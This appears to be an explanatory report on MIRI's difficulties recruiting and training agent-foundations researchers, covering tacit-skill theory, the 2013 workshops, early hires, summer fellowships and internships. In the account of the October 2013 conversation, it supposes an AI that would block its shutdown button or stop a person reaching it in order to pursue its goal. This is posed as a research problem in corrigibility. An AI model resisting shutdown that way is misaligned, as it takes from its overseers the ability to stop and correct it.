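# Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute struggled to recruit and train agent-foundations researchers

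## The research, the team and the possible explanations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute. According to the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), the founders at first wanted to bring about such systems as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. In 2013 it took up agent foundations, which is mathematical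 and conceptual research into the nature of systems that reason, make decisions and pursue goals, in the hope of making advanced AI safe.

Over the next eleven years MIRI ran workshops, summer fellowships and internships for people who might do this research, but it hired few of them. One reason may be that the work depends on a skill that people can learn only from those who already have it. Other possible reasons are more ordinary, including money, management and the possibility that good researchers looked at the work and were unimpressed.

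### What agent foundations researchers do

MIRI published its first agent-foundations research agenda in 2014. Its 2018 research update, a staff effort published under the name of Nate Soares, then executive director, described the central topic as "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, whereas a program that plays Go is not part of the board. An embedded agent has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings, is smaller than the world it has to model, must reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other.

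Soares wanted solutions to these problems to bring what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means making a topic clear enough that people can think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He did not expect them to tell engineers how to build a safe system. His example of deconfusion was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today is not, even if she is a far weaker mathematician, because later mathematicians worked out the concepts and passed them on.

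Logical induction is an example of successful agent-foundations research. It addresses questions such as how confident someone should be that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 before working it out. Standard probability theory can't answer this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must already be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities as proofs come in. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices meet its criterion if no trading strategy can make unbounded profits while risking only a finite sum. The criterion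 covers only strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time becoming unmanageable as the problem grows). The paper derives many properties that a sensible reasoner ought to have from this one criterion. For example, the algorithm learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is large and the digits are hard to predict.

The algorithm has no engineering use because it wastes computation and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to arrive. Its inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A newcomer can check a proof line by line, but she cannot run the algorithm on a task and watch a score go up, and a correct proof does not settle whether the theorem was worth proving. Soares conceded that people had to discern this kind of progress "mostly via abstract arguments".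 Some outside recognition came from *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which describes the method as the "crown jewel" of the literature on uncertainty about logical facts. But that praise comes from within a small specialism, so it is weak evidence of how the wider field of AI saw the work.

### Tacit skill

The idea that some knowledge resists being written down goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, whose starting point in *The Tacit Dimension* was that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses cycling as an early example. A rider can keep her balance without knowing how, or while holding a mistaken theory of how. Polanyi thought the same was true of intellectual skills. A medical student can memorise the symptoms in a textbook and still fail to recognise the disease in a patient, because recognising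 it takes practice under a teacher. On Polanyi's account, the expert attends to the whole and only relies on the details, and so cannot list them. In agent foundations, the corresponding skill would be research taste, meaning judgement about which problems, approaches and partial results are worth pursuing.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, looked for such knowledge in laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed attempts to copy a new high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their staff, and later did the same at five in North America. Nobody he interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and a lot had been published. The builders learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging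 staff. People who knew all the details but had never built a laser could not teach others to build one.

Often the teachers did not know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group could not overcome the difficulties and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked perfectly well. Collins summarised the study in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, writing that contact with a successful builder was necessary but not always enough, and that scientists did not know whether they had the skill until they tried.

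It is unclear how far this carries over to mathematics. Collins chose the laser partly because it suited his argument, since the know-how was new and much of it was embodied in visible hardware. He held that the point also applies to algebra and theoretical science, but he argued this on philosophical grounds, without comparable observations. Some laboratories also withheld information deliberately. Those that felt they were competing answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more, so some of what visitors learned was information the hosts could have written down but preferred not to.

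Collins could also tell who had the skill by whether their laser worked, and eventually so could the learners. Agent foundations has no comparable check. The people who judged whether a newcomer had acquired the skill were largely those who were supposed to have it themselves, so the tacit-skill explanation is easier to assert than to test.

A later study, Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), defines tacit knowledge more usefully, as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but which "cannot be, or has not been, set out" in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The words "has not been" matter here because the remedy is better writing if MIRI's researchers could have explained their judgement but never did, and apprenticeship if they could not have explained it.

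The study was about measuring how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. A Moscow group had reported very slow energy loss for about twenty years, but no Western laboratory could match its results. A Glasgow team managed it in June 1999, after spending a week in Moscow and twice hosting a Moscow physicist. Among other things, they learned patience from him, because he would vary the settings for days before accepting a disappointing result. They had also come to trust the Russians within a few days of arriving in Moscow, about a year before their own success, and that trust kept them going through repeated failures. The team acquired skill and conviction together, and people who spent time at MIRI may well have done something similar.

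### Finding, judging and onboarding

An organisation can run short of researchers because it does not find capable people, misjudges the ones it finds, or takes on people who never become productive. Finding them means getting them to hear of the research and want to try it. Judging them means deciding, perhaps after a few days together, whether someone with no record in the subject could do the research. The organisation can accept the wrong people or reject the right ones, and wrong rejections are hard to detect. Onboarding runs from a person's first serious contact with the research to their first independent contribution.

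A short summer course advertises the work, serves as a long interview and teaches something, so it is hard to tell from attendance figures alone what went wrong. If thirty people attended and one was hired, that could mean that the teaching failed, that MIRI set a very high bar, or that the participants preferred other jobs. Tacit skill would mainly explain trouble with onboarding, but it could also explain trouble with judging candidates if only people with research taste can recognise it in others.

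### Seven explanations and what would favour them

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A tacit skill that people can learn | Newcomers who have only the papers stall, while similar newcomers who work beside an experienced researcher start to contribute |
| Rare ability | The few who succeed do so quickly and with little teaching; more contact does not help the rest |
| Required agreement with a worldview | Technically strong candidates drop out over MIRI's picture of AI risk, and those who stay come to share it before they produce much |
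| Weak management and recruiting | Candidates wait for answers and interns lack supervision; a better-run group gets more out of similar people |
| Low pay or scarce funds | Candidates turn down offers over salary; hiring rises when income rises |
| Secrecy | Hiring and collaboration worsen after November 2018, having gone better before |
| Doubts about the research | Able people understand the work, agree that advanced AI is dangerous, and still choose to do something else |

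The explanations in the first two rows are the hardest to tell apart. If a visitor does well after three weeks among MIRI's researchers, the contact may have taught her something, or MIRI may have invited her because she already had what the work requires. Only a comparison with equally promising people who did not visit would distinguish the two.

Soares's 2018 update contains evidence relevant to nearly every row. In support of the tacit-skill explanation, he reported that he kept finding "deep misunderstandings" among people who had read MIRI's papers and tried to infer the motivation behind them. But he also wrote that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing, and he apologised for papers that failed to say what he had been confused about. The papers therefore failed to convey their motivation partly because they were poorly explained.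 This problem is not peculiar to MIRI, and mathematics departments produce new researchers every year despite it. *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, a reply to the mathematician William Thurston, concedes that traditional papers are "a poor way to introduce a subject", though it defends them as the means to full mastery.

The same document supports the explanation that few people had the ability to do this work. Soares wrote that, until the new programme of 2017, MIRI knew how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician" and required an extremely close fit on research taste. This describes whom MIRI looked for, but doesn't show that nobody else could have done the work. Such a demanding filter would produce few hires in either case.

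Soares said that many people who end up finding MIRI convincing first think its worldview weird or wrong, and change their minds after "some months or years" of exposure. That is a long time to wait for a recruit, but an apprenticeship might be expected to take about as long. Polanyi wrote that "to learn by example is to submit to authority", in a passage that appears in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*. He thought that an apprentice absorbs rules the master cannot state by imitating the master uncritically. If he was right, a newcomer who does not take MIRI's judgement on trust will also learn less of the craft, and an observer would struggle to tell whether her doubts or her lack of skill held her back.

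A person can share MIRI's alarm about AI and still think that theorems about idealised reasoners won't help, so doubts about the research are distinct from disagreement over the worldview. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would regard even its newer work as "of academic interest but of no practical interest". Low pay seems a weaker explanation by his account. He said it was false that MIRI could not pay people enough and reported "significant financial success over the past year", though funds remained something of a constraint. However, a recruiting pitch is not the best source on salaries, and his claim covers 2018 rather than the early years, when MIRI had less money.

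Of the possible explanations, secrecy is the easiest to assign a date to. MIRI predicted in its update that keeping results private would give it "a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers", but this cannot account for anything that went wrong before the policy existed. The update contains much less about management. The people in charge are poorly placed to report on themselves, so the useful evidence has to come from candidates, interns and former staff.

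### Whether MIRI was trying to grow

All seven explanations assume that MIRI wanted more agent-foundations researchers and could not get them. At times it may simply not have tried. In a footnote to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI stated that in 2021 and 2022 the agent-foundations team stayed the same size and that "we didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team". A flat headcount in those years is no evidence of a scarce skill. Any reading of the hiring figures has to take account of what MIRI was aiming at in the year concerned:

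- 2013: MIRI made agent foundations its research focus and held a series of research workshops.
- 2014: It published its first research agenda.
- 2015 to 2019: It ran summer fellowships and internships for mathematically minded newcomers.
- 2016: Garrabrant and colleagues released the logical induction paper.
- 2017: MIRI began a second, engineering-heavy research programme, which became its main focus until 2020 and for which it sought programmers.
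- November 2018: It announced that it would keep most new results internal.
- December 2020: Soares wrote that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed".
- 2021 to 2022: MIRI looked for new plans and supported agent foundations on a smaller scale.
- 2023: It shifted its strategy towards policy and public communication, which MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called its new top priority.
- June 2024: MIRI (2024) announced that the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

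## The 2013 research workshops and the first two hires

MIRI's plans for recruiting mathematicians go back to 2012, the year before it took up agent foundations. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, posted that year, described the people MIRI wanted. ("Friendly AI" was MIRI's name at the time for an AI that has humane values and keeps them as it improves itself.) Recruits needed mathematical ability at about the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They also had to be altruistic, trustworthy, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. According to the post, the number of people on Earth who met every condition might be very close to zero. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest to change, so MIRI meant to find people who had it, train them in the rest, and try out the most committed for three months. One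 reader objected that past research was a better guide than contest results, and another replied that young people rarely have any past research.

A year later, MIRI adopted a strategy that required much less of newcomers. MIRI (2013) argued that any mathematician with the right background can grasp a crisply stated problem very quickly, and may want to work on it even without sharing MIRI's view of its importance. It cited Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, who had commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours. If this was right, newcomers would need only a good description of the problem, not an apprenticeship or a change of worldview.

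MIRI did not think this held for all its work. Some questions, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them crisply, and MIRI hoped to turn them into mathematics over time. Strategic research covers forecasting and deciding what to do about AI risk. MIRI wrote that few people had the knowledge and analytic ability for it, and that others found it hard to catch up because most of the existing analysis "hasn't been written up clearly". In Collins's terms, this was knowledge that nobody had yet set out, and MIRI expected a forthcoming book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to help.

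But the same strategy recommended a visiting fellowship as often the best way to get up to speed even on the mathematics, so MIRI evidently thought personal contact helped there too.

### From four participants to thirteen

The workshops grew out of a trial in November 2012, when Yudkowsky and three others spent a week on what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI is building a successor that acts only on what it can prove, and tries to establish beforehand that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem states that a formal system of ordinary strength can prove "if this sentence is provable here, then it is true" only if it can already prove the sentence. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The AI could still trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than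 the one before.

The group looked for a way round this in a related theorem by Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently rich and consistent formal language cannot define its own truth. They replaced true and false with probabilities, and let the system know its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error. For example, a sentence G might assert that its own probability is below one half. A system that knew its probabilities exactly would contradict itself, because giving G less than one half would make it certain of G, and giving G one half or more would make it certain that G was false. A system that knows them only approximately can give G exactly one half, because it is sure that the figure is very close to one half but not whether it is below. The group proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but did not give a way to compute one.

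Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, included Yudkowsky's account of the week in a newsletter (Muehlhauser, 2013). Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, arrived with the central idea. All four then spent the week proving that successive versions of it would fail, until they found one that looked like it might work. So the success that inspired the later workshops owed a good deal to a visitor who needed little teaching, though the others helped repair his idea.

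In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops were meant to identify people MIRI should hire, expose more researchers to the agenda, and make progress on open problems. MIRI expected most workshops to cost only about $5,000 each. The lack of hires in 2013 was partly deliberate. MIRI was somewhat short of money for new researchers, but it also preferred to learn from cheap experiments before hiring anyone.

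In April 2013 Yudkowsky and eleven visitors tried as many problems as they could to learn which problems were tractable and who was likely to contribute. Only five researchers stayed for the full three weeks. Later workshops had narrower topics, and each of that year's workshops opened with a day or two of tutorials. The table combines Muehlhauser's review with MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list that names the participants.

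| Workshop | Participants | Length | Topic | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | 4 | 1 week | Löbian obstacle | The probabilistic treatment of truth |
| April 2013, Berkeley | 12 | 3 weeks | Many problems at once | A better version of the November result; programs that cooperate by proving things about each other; a new approach to the Löbian obstacle |
| July 2013, Berkeley | 8 | 1 week | Löbian obstacle, uncertainty about logical facts | A proof that one way of learning general laws can give zero probability to more complex truths |
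| September 2013, Berkeley | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory | New toy problems and some progress on formalising a decision theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | 11 | 1 week | Self-reflective agents | Groundwork for December |
| December 2013, Berkeley | 13 | 1 week | Self-reflective agents | Seven short technical reports |
| May 2014, Berkeley | 9 | 9 days | Various | A technical report |

### Attendance and Muehlhauser's lessons

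Thirty-five researchers, counting Yudkowsky, took part in the five workshops of 2013, and 21 of them came only once. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of those in mathematics and four in computer science, but only three were assistant professors or above. First-time visitors rated how happy they were to have come at a median of 8.5 out of 10.

MIRI had little trouble attracting interest. Between June and the end of the year it received 227 applications, not counting spam and people plainly unable to do mathematical research. It had judged 60 applicants promising and had 47 applications left to process. Twenty-three of the promising applicants attended a workshop that year, and about half of those were people MIRI had barely known or not known at all. "Promising" is a much lower bar than "ready to hire", but these figures suggest that able young people had heard of the work. Experienced people were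 scarcer. Almost all the participants were under 30 with few publications, and Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI needed people who knew more of the existing mathematics and had written papers for peer review.

He judged that the workshops had met all three aims, though exposure had led to less independent work than he had hoped. He estimated that MIRI had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. But he added that Yudkowsky alone, counting his unpublished work, had made far more progress in those twelve years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Outsiders could not check this, but if it was true, much of what a newcomer needed to know was in Yudkowsky's head or private notes.

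Muehlhauser still thought that people with no interest in AI risk could do much of the research, provided they found the problems interesting as mathematics, and he had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. But he also reported that the people who had made by far the most progress were those who approached the problems with Friendly AI in mind. Others could work all day on something very close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing useful to it. This seriously qualifies the strategy's assumption, because a mathematician can understand the stated problem perfectly and still choose the wrong line of attack. Such researchers may have lacked research taste, or may simply not have shared MIRI's goal. MIRI may also have undervalued results that did not fit its own approach, since its staff decided what counted as progress.

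Muehlhauser took some of the blame for the poor uptake. The top researchers MIRI hoped to work with complained most often that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to make. But better writing took time, and a paper on the Löbian obstacle had taken about two months of researchers' time. MIRI therefore tried having Yudkowsky post rough notes on Facebook for a colleague, Robby Bensinger, to turn into readable articles.

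### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed all this with three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science who had taken part in the April workshop; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, contains Yudkowsky's most direct statement that his skill was tacit. Asked what equipped him for these problems, he replied that he mostly didn't know. He said he had written up many other reasoning skills and would write this one up too, as a list of exercises, if it were crisp enough.

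When the others pressed Yudkowsky for an example, he said people who invented schemes for safe AI rarely asked how those schemes could fail, as a computer-security expert would. Karnofsky answered that self-criticism is standard practice in research, and that people often say foolish things about a subject before it becomes a proper field. Amodei thought the argument was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's evidence for a special skill came from Friendly AI, and the value of that field was part of what they were debating. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky rated people by whether they agreed with what he took to be obvious. Yudkowsky could see why it looked that way from outside, but said he trusted his observations more than any theory about them.

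The critics were right that this is weak evidence of a rare skill, because it rested on Yudkowsky's judgement. He did make one prediction that fits the tacit-skill explanation. Yudkowsky said that Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician from Bristol who had been working on these problems for many weeks, might be starting to acquire the skill through practice, but that he would believe it when he saw it.

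Steinhardt argued that for at least their first hundred hours, MIRI should judge newcomers by more general abilities rather than by their specific proposals. A seven-day workshop at eight hours a day is only 56 hours, so if he was right, MIRI could easily have dismissed people who would have done well with more time.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that he did not regard the Löbian obstacle as a big obstacle to building AI, and that a future theory might avoid it altogether. He valued it because it gave other people something definite to work on, and he found such problems extremely hard to isolate. Steinhardt was surprised. He had heard Yudkowsky call the obstacle minor several times, but had taken him to mean a small difficulty that AI researchers would still have to overcome. Personal contact had thus failed to convey why even this well-defined problem mattered to MIRI. The paper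 contained the kind of example Steinhardt said would have helped, but he had only skimmed it.

Later Yudkowsky proposed a new problem, to design an AI that rewrites its own code but keeps a working shutdown button. Steinhardt turned this into a program that reads a signal every thousand steps and halts if the signal is 1. Yudkowsky rejected this because it left out the AI's goals. An AI whose goal is to build the highest possible stack of red blocks will build a lower one if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to block the button. Steinhardt then asked for a system that pursues its goal as well as it can while always obeying the signal. Yudkowsky replied that this system would still stop a person from reaching the button before the signal came. Steinhardt then said he understood which problem Yudkowsky cared about, but he still didn't think it was the right one to work on yet. In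 a few minutes of talk he had received several corrections that a written description would have had to anticipate, though a better description might have done so.

In the agreed summary that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt and Amodei argued that describing a problem in plain English is enough, because academics are trained to formalise problems once they understand them. Yudkowsky thought people who could do this were too rare to rely on. He expected that MIRI would have to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before it could hand over the rest. He thought outside mathematicians could speed up the final part of the work but could not take over from the few people who knew how to pose the problems. MIRI did not test Steinhardt and Amodei's approach on any scale in 2013, and Yudkowsky objected that a test would be costly.

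Steinhardt attributed much of the difficulty to presentation. According to notes that MIRI (2014) also published, he told Muehlhauser in a January conversation that cultural and communication differences might hinder MIRI more than the number of unfamiliar ideas it asked people to accept. He would have started with software errors in increasingly common autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper that took this approach, but some people had not been excited by it.

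### Fallenstein and Soares

In March 2014 MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired two participants from the 2013 workshops, Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had attended four of the five workshops, more than any other visitor, and had contributed to several new results, including one from the April workshop. Muehlhauser listed Fallenstein among those who knew the problems before the tutorials.

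Soares learned much faster. He was a software engineer at Google in Seattle, and he prepared by working through much of a list of recommended courses that MIRI had put online in March 2013. Muehlhauser wrote that Soares could not have attended a workshop that year without first studying several of the textbooks on the list. At the December workshop, his first, Soares wrote one of the seven reports listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). MIRI made him a research associate while he was still at Google. He thought then that he should certainly not be at the top of its list for a full-time post, but he joined the staff in April 2014. By his own count, he wrote twelve papers over about a year, nine of them as main author. He also compiled MIRI's research agenda and its study guide for newcomers.

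This is weaker evidence that text is enough than it first appears, because the textbooks taught him mathematics, which nobody claims is tacit in the relevant sense, and he did not produce research for MIRI until he had met its researchers. His December report was about a construction named after Fallenstein, and the two were soon writing papers together. A week is a short apprenticeship, but the Glasgow physicists in Collins's sapphire study also spent only a week in Moscow, though the Russian also made two return visits. Soares's case therefore fits an account in which researchers learn the background from books and the rest through a little contact with other researchers.

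Rare ability could explain Soares's rapid progress equally well. About a dozen people wrote to MIRI about the course list in 2013, and Soares was the only person Muehlhauser could name who had reached a workshop by using it. Muehlhauser believed that many more had used the list, but nobody recorded how far they got. Without knowing what happened to other people who read the same books, or how Soares would have done if MIRI had turned him away in December, one cannot tell how much of his progress came from what he learned and how much from the ability he already had. His case does show that onboarding could take months rather than years, at least for someone with his drive. The number of papers also doesn't measure their quality, on which outside experts later disagreed with MIRI.

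### Growth to 2016

MIRI held only one research workshop in 2014, to give its researchers time to write up existing results and to concentrate on recruiting. It invited only people who had attended before. Muehlhauser told supporters that these participants would need less preparation before they reached the newest work. Saving this time was sensible with so few researchers, but it meant that no newcomer learned the subject at a MIRI research workshop that year.

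MIRI also gave newcomers other routes into its research by publishing the agenda and the study guide, inviting eight visiting researchers for days or weeks at a time, and launching MIRIx, a programme of local groups that met to study its research. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports 14 active groups and about 85 people who had attended at least one of their workshops. Muehlhauser still thought the research programme had grown less than he intended, mainly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts. He put less weight on money. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, far below its original target, but it had chosen to put its effort into recruiting instead of fundraising. The evidence for that year suggests that a shortage of management time limited growth more than any difficulty in passing on the skill, though Muehlhauser was assessing his own organisation.

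By March 2015 MIRI had four full-time researchers, up from one at the start of 2014. In a public question session in October 2016, MIRI (2016) named six researchers it had hired since the beginning of 2014 and two more who had agreed to join. According to the attendance lists, seven of the eight had been at a workshop in 2013. The exception was Scott Garrabrant, lead author of the logical induction paper, who visited MIRI in 2014 and attended a workshop in May 2015 before it hired him. So MIRI had worked in person with all eight before they joined. This does not show that the contact made them productive, because a small organisation will naturally hire people it has met.

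MIRI now planned to expand the research team to between 13 and 17 people in the medium term, and hoped to double its size within a year or two. It had begun a summer fellows programme to find more candidates, and believed its administrative staff could already support a team of that size. Its idea of a suitable recruit had changed since 2013, when its strategy assumed that MIRI would supply mathematicians with problems. It now wanted people who could find the problems themselves. Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers hired in 2015, said the ideal recruit can take a thorny philosophical problem and break off parts of it to formalise. Soares, by then executive director, added that the ideal researcher has an independent view of what aligning AI requires and does not just work on whatever looks interesting.

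## Summer fellowships and internships, 2015 to 2019

The research workshops let MIRI try out mathematicians for about a week at a time. In 2015 MIRI added a longer course for newcomers, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which it ran each summer with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. MIRI also took on a few interns, who stayed longer than the fellows and worked directly on its research.

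### What fellows did

The first programme ran from 7 to 26 July 2015. MIRI covered the costs and paid CFAR $85,000 to develop and teach the course. CFAR (2015) described the aim as "identifying and developing promising math research talent". CFAR had to write a lot of new material for the course and dropped most of its other goals for the year.

Some of the teaching covered general reasoning rather than mathematics. In double crux, for example, two people who disagree look for the underlying question whose answer might change both their minds. MIRI said in its *2016 Summer Program Recap* (2016) that the programmes had helped it find staff, but that their main purpose was to build problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition and to give a crash course in its current projects.

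By 2019 the course lasted 16 days. Fellows lived at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, with free food and lodging, and had to keep the period clear of other commitments. They took CFAR's classes, learned how MIRI saw AI safety, and spent several days working with MIRI staff on open questions. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) lists four skills that fellows were to improve:

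- understanding how their own minds work, so as to allow for their biases;
- noticing when an argument does not hold together, which CFAR linked to deconfusion;
- knowing the main disagreements in AI safety and the arguments behind them;
- making progress on research questions of their own.

For the last of these, a fellow had to be able to find a good question and "sniff out promising threads", which is very close to what earlier sections called research taste. CFAR and MIRI evidently thought that people could improve at it in two weeks by practising beside researchers.

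The programme had a narrower audience than AIRCS, the workshops for programmers that MIRI and CFAR also ran. Colm Ó Riain, MIRI's head of growth, told one applicant that the fellows programme had more mathematics and suited people interested in embedded agency.

### Applications and places

| Year | Length | Applications | Places or attendees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 weeks | – | – |
| 2016 | 16 days | – | 14 attendees |
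| 2017 | – | 50 | 20 places |
| 2018 | 18 days | over 170 | 30 places |
| 2019 | 16 days | – | – |

Application figures in MIRI (2018) imply that MIRI had places for 40 per cent of applicants in 2017 and at most 18 per cent in 2018. The number of places rose by half while applications more than tripled. The announcement *AI Summer Fellows Program* had mentioned only 20 to 24 participants, so MIRI may have enlarged the 2018 course because so many people applied. MIRI called the applicants an "extremely strong" group. It therefore did not struggle to find mathematically minded people willing to give up part of a summer, at least by 2018.

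The 2019 programme was the fifth annual one, according to CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open* (2019), and seems to have been the last. Because of the pandemic, CFAR went on what it called a sabbatical in June 2020, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

### Fellows who joined MIRI

Soares called the 2015 programme "a resounding success". He said that many participants had gained relevant skills and that it had led directly to several hires. A year later MIRI counted one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 group. The gains in skill are harder to check than the hires. CFAR had devised a measure of how useful participants were before and after its training, but found it too unwieldy and socially awkward to use regularly.

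The full-time researcher was Garrabrant, who joined in December 2015. He had already made progress on MIRI's problems before the programme, as a graduate student in Los Angeles. In case studies published by CFAR (2017), he said that the programme had surrounded him with people who made him excited about working at MIRI, and that he then finished his PhD in five months instead of a year. Without the programme he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken a postdoctoral post in combinatorics instead. So the programme brought him to MIRI sooner, and may have kept him from going elsewhere, but MIRI did not have to teach him how to do the research.

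MIRI had a similar history with Mihály Bárász, the other person it offered a job that summer, who had attended one of the 2013 workshops. Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, credited both offers to the summer's events as a whole, which included six workshops besides the fellows programme. MIRI announced in its *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) that Bárász would start later that year, but in October 2016 it still described him as someone who had agreed to join.

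Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a better example of someone the course changed. He was a graduate student in logic at Berkeley and had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute to AI safety. The course persuaded him he did not have to wait for permission. He became a research associate, helped with the logical induction paper, and joined the research staff in 2017. He also said CFAR's training had improved his research, especially by making him think about the big picture. This is the clearest testimony that the course passed on something like research taste, but he credited CFAR's methods, and the agent-foundations researchers did not work at CFAR.

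Other MIRI researchers described the effect of CFAR's ordinary workshops similarly. MIRI had talked to Benja Fallenstein about a job before July 2013, but Fallenstein could not face leaving a PhD programme until a conversation with a CFAR instructor. Patrick LaVictoire, who joined MIRI in 2015, guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30 to about 60 per cent. Jessica Taylor thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that she would never have joined without her CFAR workshop, and that CFAR had made her 15 to 20 per cent more productive. Soares attributed 5 to 10 per cent of MIRI's research output to what staff had gained from CFAR. CFAR picked these cases to show its influence, and such effects are hard to measure, but the researchers gave CFAR much more credit for their decision to join MIRI than for the quality of their work.

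Nick Tarleton took longer to join MIRI. According to MIRI (2017), he worked with the institute on the consequences of proposed goal systems for AI at the first summer programme, and became a researcher there two years later. Eric Bruylant, another 2015 fellow, went to Arbital, a startup building a website for discussing complicated subjects. He had heard about it while in the Bay Area for the course.

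The later programmes are harder to trace. MIRI wrote in its *2016 in Review* (2017) that it had slowed its growth in 2016 after doubling its research team in 2015, so if it hired none of that year's 14 fellows, that would be weak evidence about their ability. It added three research staff in 2018 but did not attribute any of these hires to the fellows programme. There is no overall count of how many fellows joined MIRI, went to other AI safety groups, or left the field.

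The 2018 fellows ended their course with a burst of blog posts, and MIRI thought the course had explored alignment problems in more depth than earlier ones and started more lasting collaborations. In 2019, fellows spent a day writing up their ideas in public. In its *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019), MIRI highlighted posts by Adele Lopez, Daniel Kokotajlo, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, including one that extended the work on logical induction. Some participants could evidently produce work that interested MIRI during the course or very soon after it, though at least one of them, Hubinger, had already been a MIRI intern.

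Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, gave CFAR $1,035,000 in 2016, although it thought CFAR's management and operations were below the standard it normally expected. In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, it named the 2015 fellows programme as a possible exception because the programme seemed to have recruited researchers for MIRI. By the time it published this account, it had finished evaluating MIRI and put a much lower value on helping MIRI recruit, though it remained quite unsure.

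### The internships

Interns had a project to work on and more time than fellows. MIRI's three interns in 2015 had rather modest tasks. Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman tidied up and consolidated old results, while Jack Gallagher worked on a programming project in type theory, a branch of logic used in software that checks proofs. Interns learn the existing material from such tasks but get less practice in choosing problems.

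In 2018 MIRI ran a ten-week summer internship for six people, who also attended that year's fellows programme. They pursued several independent lines of research, with most of the work on tiling agents, agents that can build successors and trust them to keep the same goals. This is hard partly because of the Löbian obstacle. Interns also wrote up early research on subsystem alignment, the problem of stopping parts of an AI system from working against the whole. That August they joined a weekend workshop with interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI (2018) listed seven participants from MIRI, one more than MIRI's count of its interns.

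MIRI hosted three more interns later in the year. Its nine interns stayed for about two and a half months each on average, and MIRI put the cost at about $170,000, or roughly $18,900 per intern and $7,600 per intern per month. The full cost may have been higher, because MIRI gave this figure when explaining why it had spent more than planned and did not say whether it included internships already in the budget. Either way, the internships were a small part of the $3.75 million MIRI spent in 2018.

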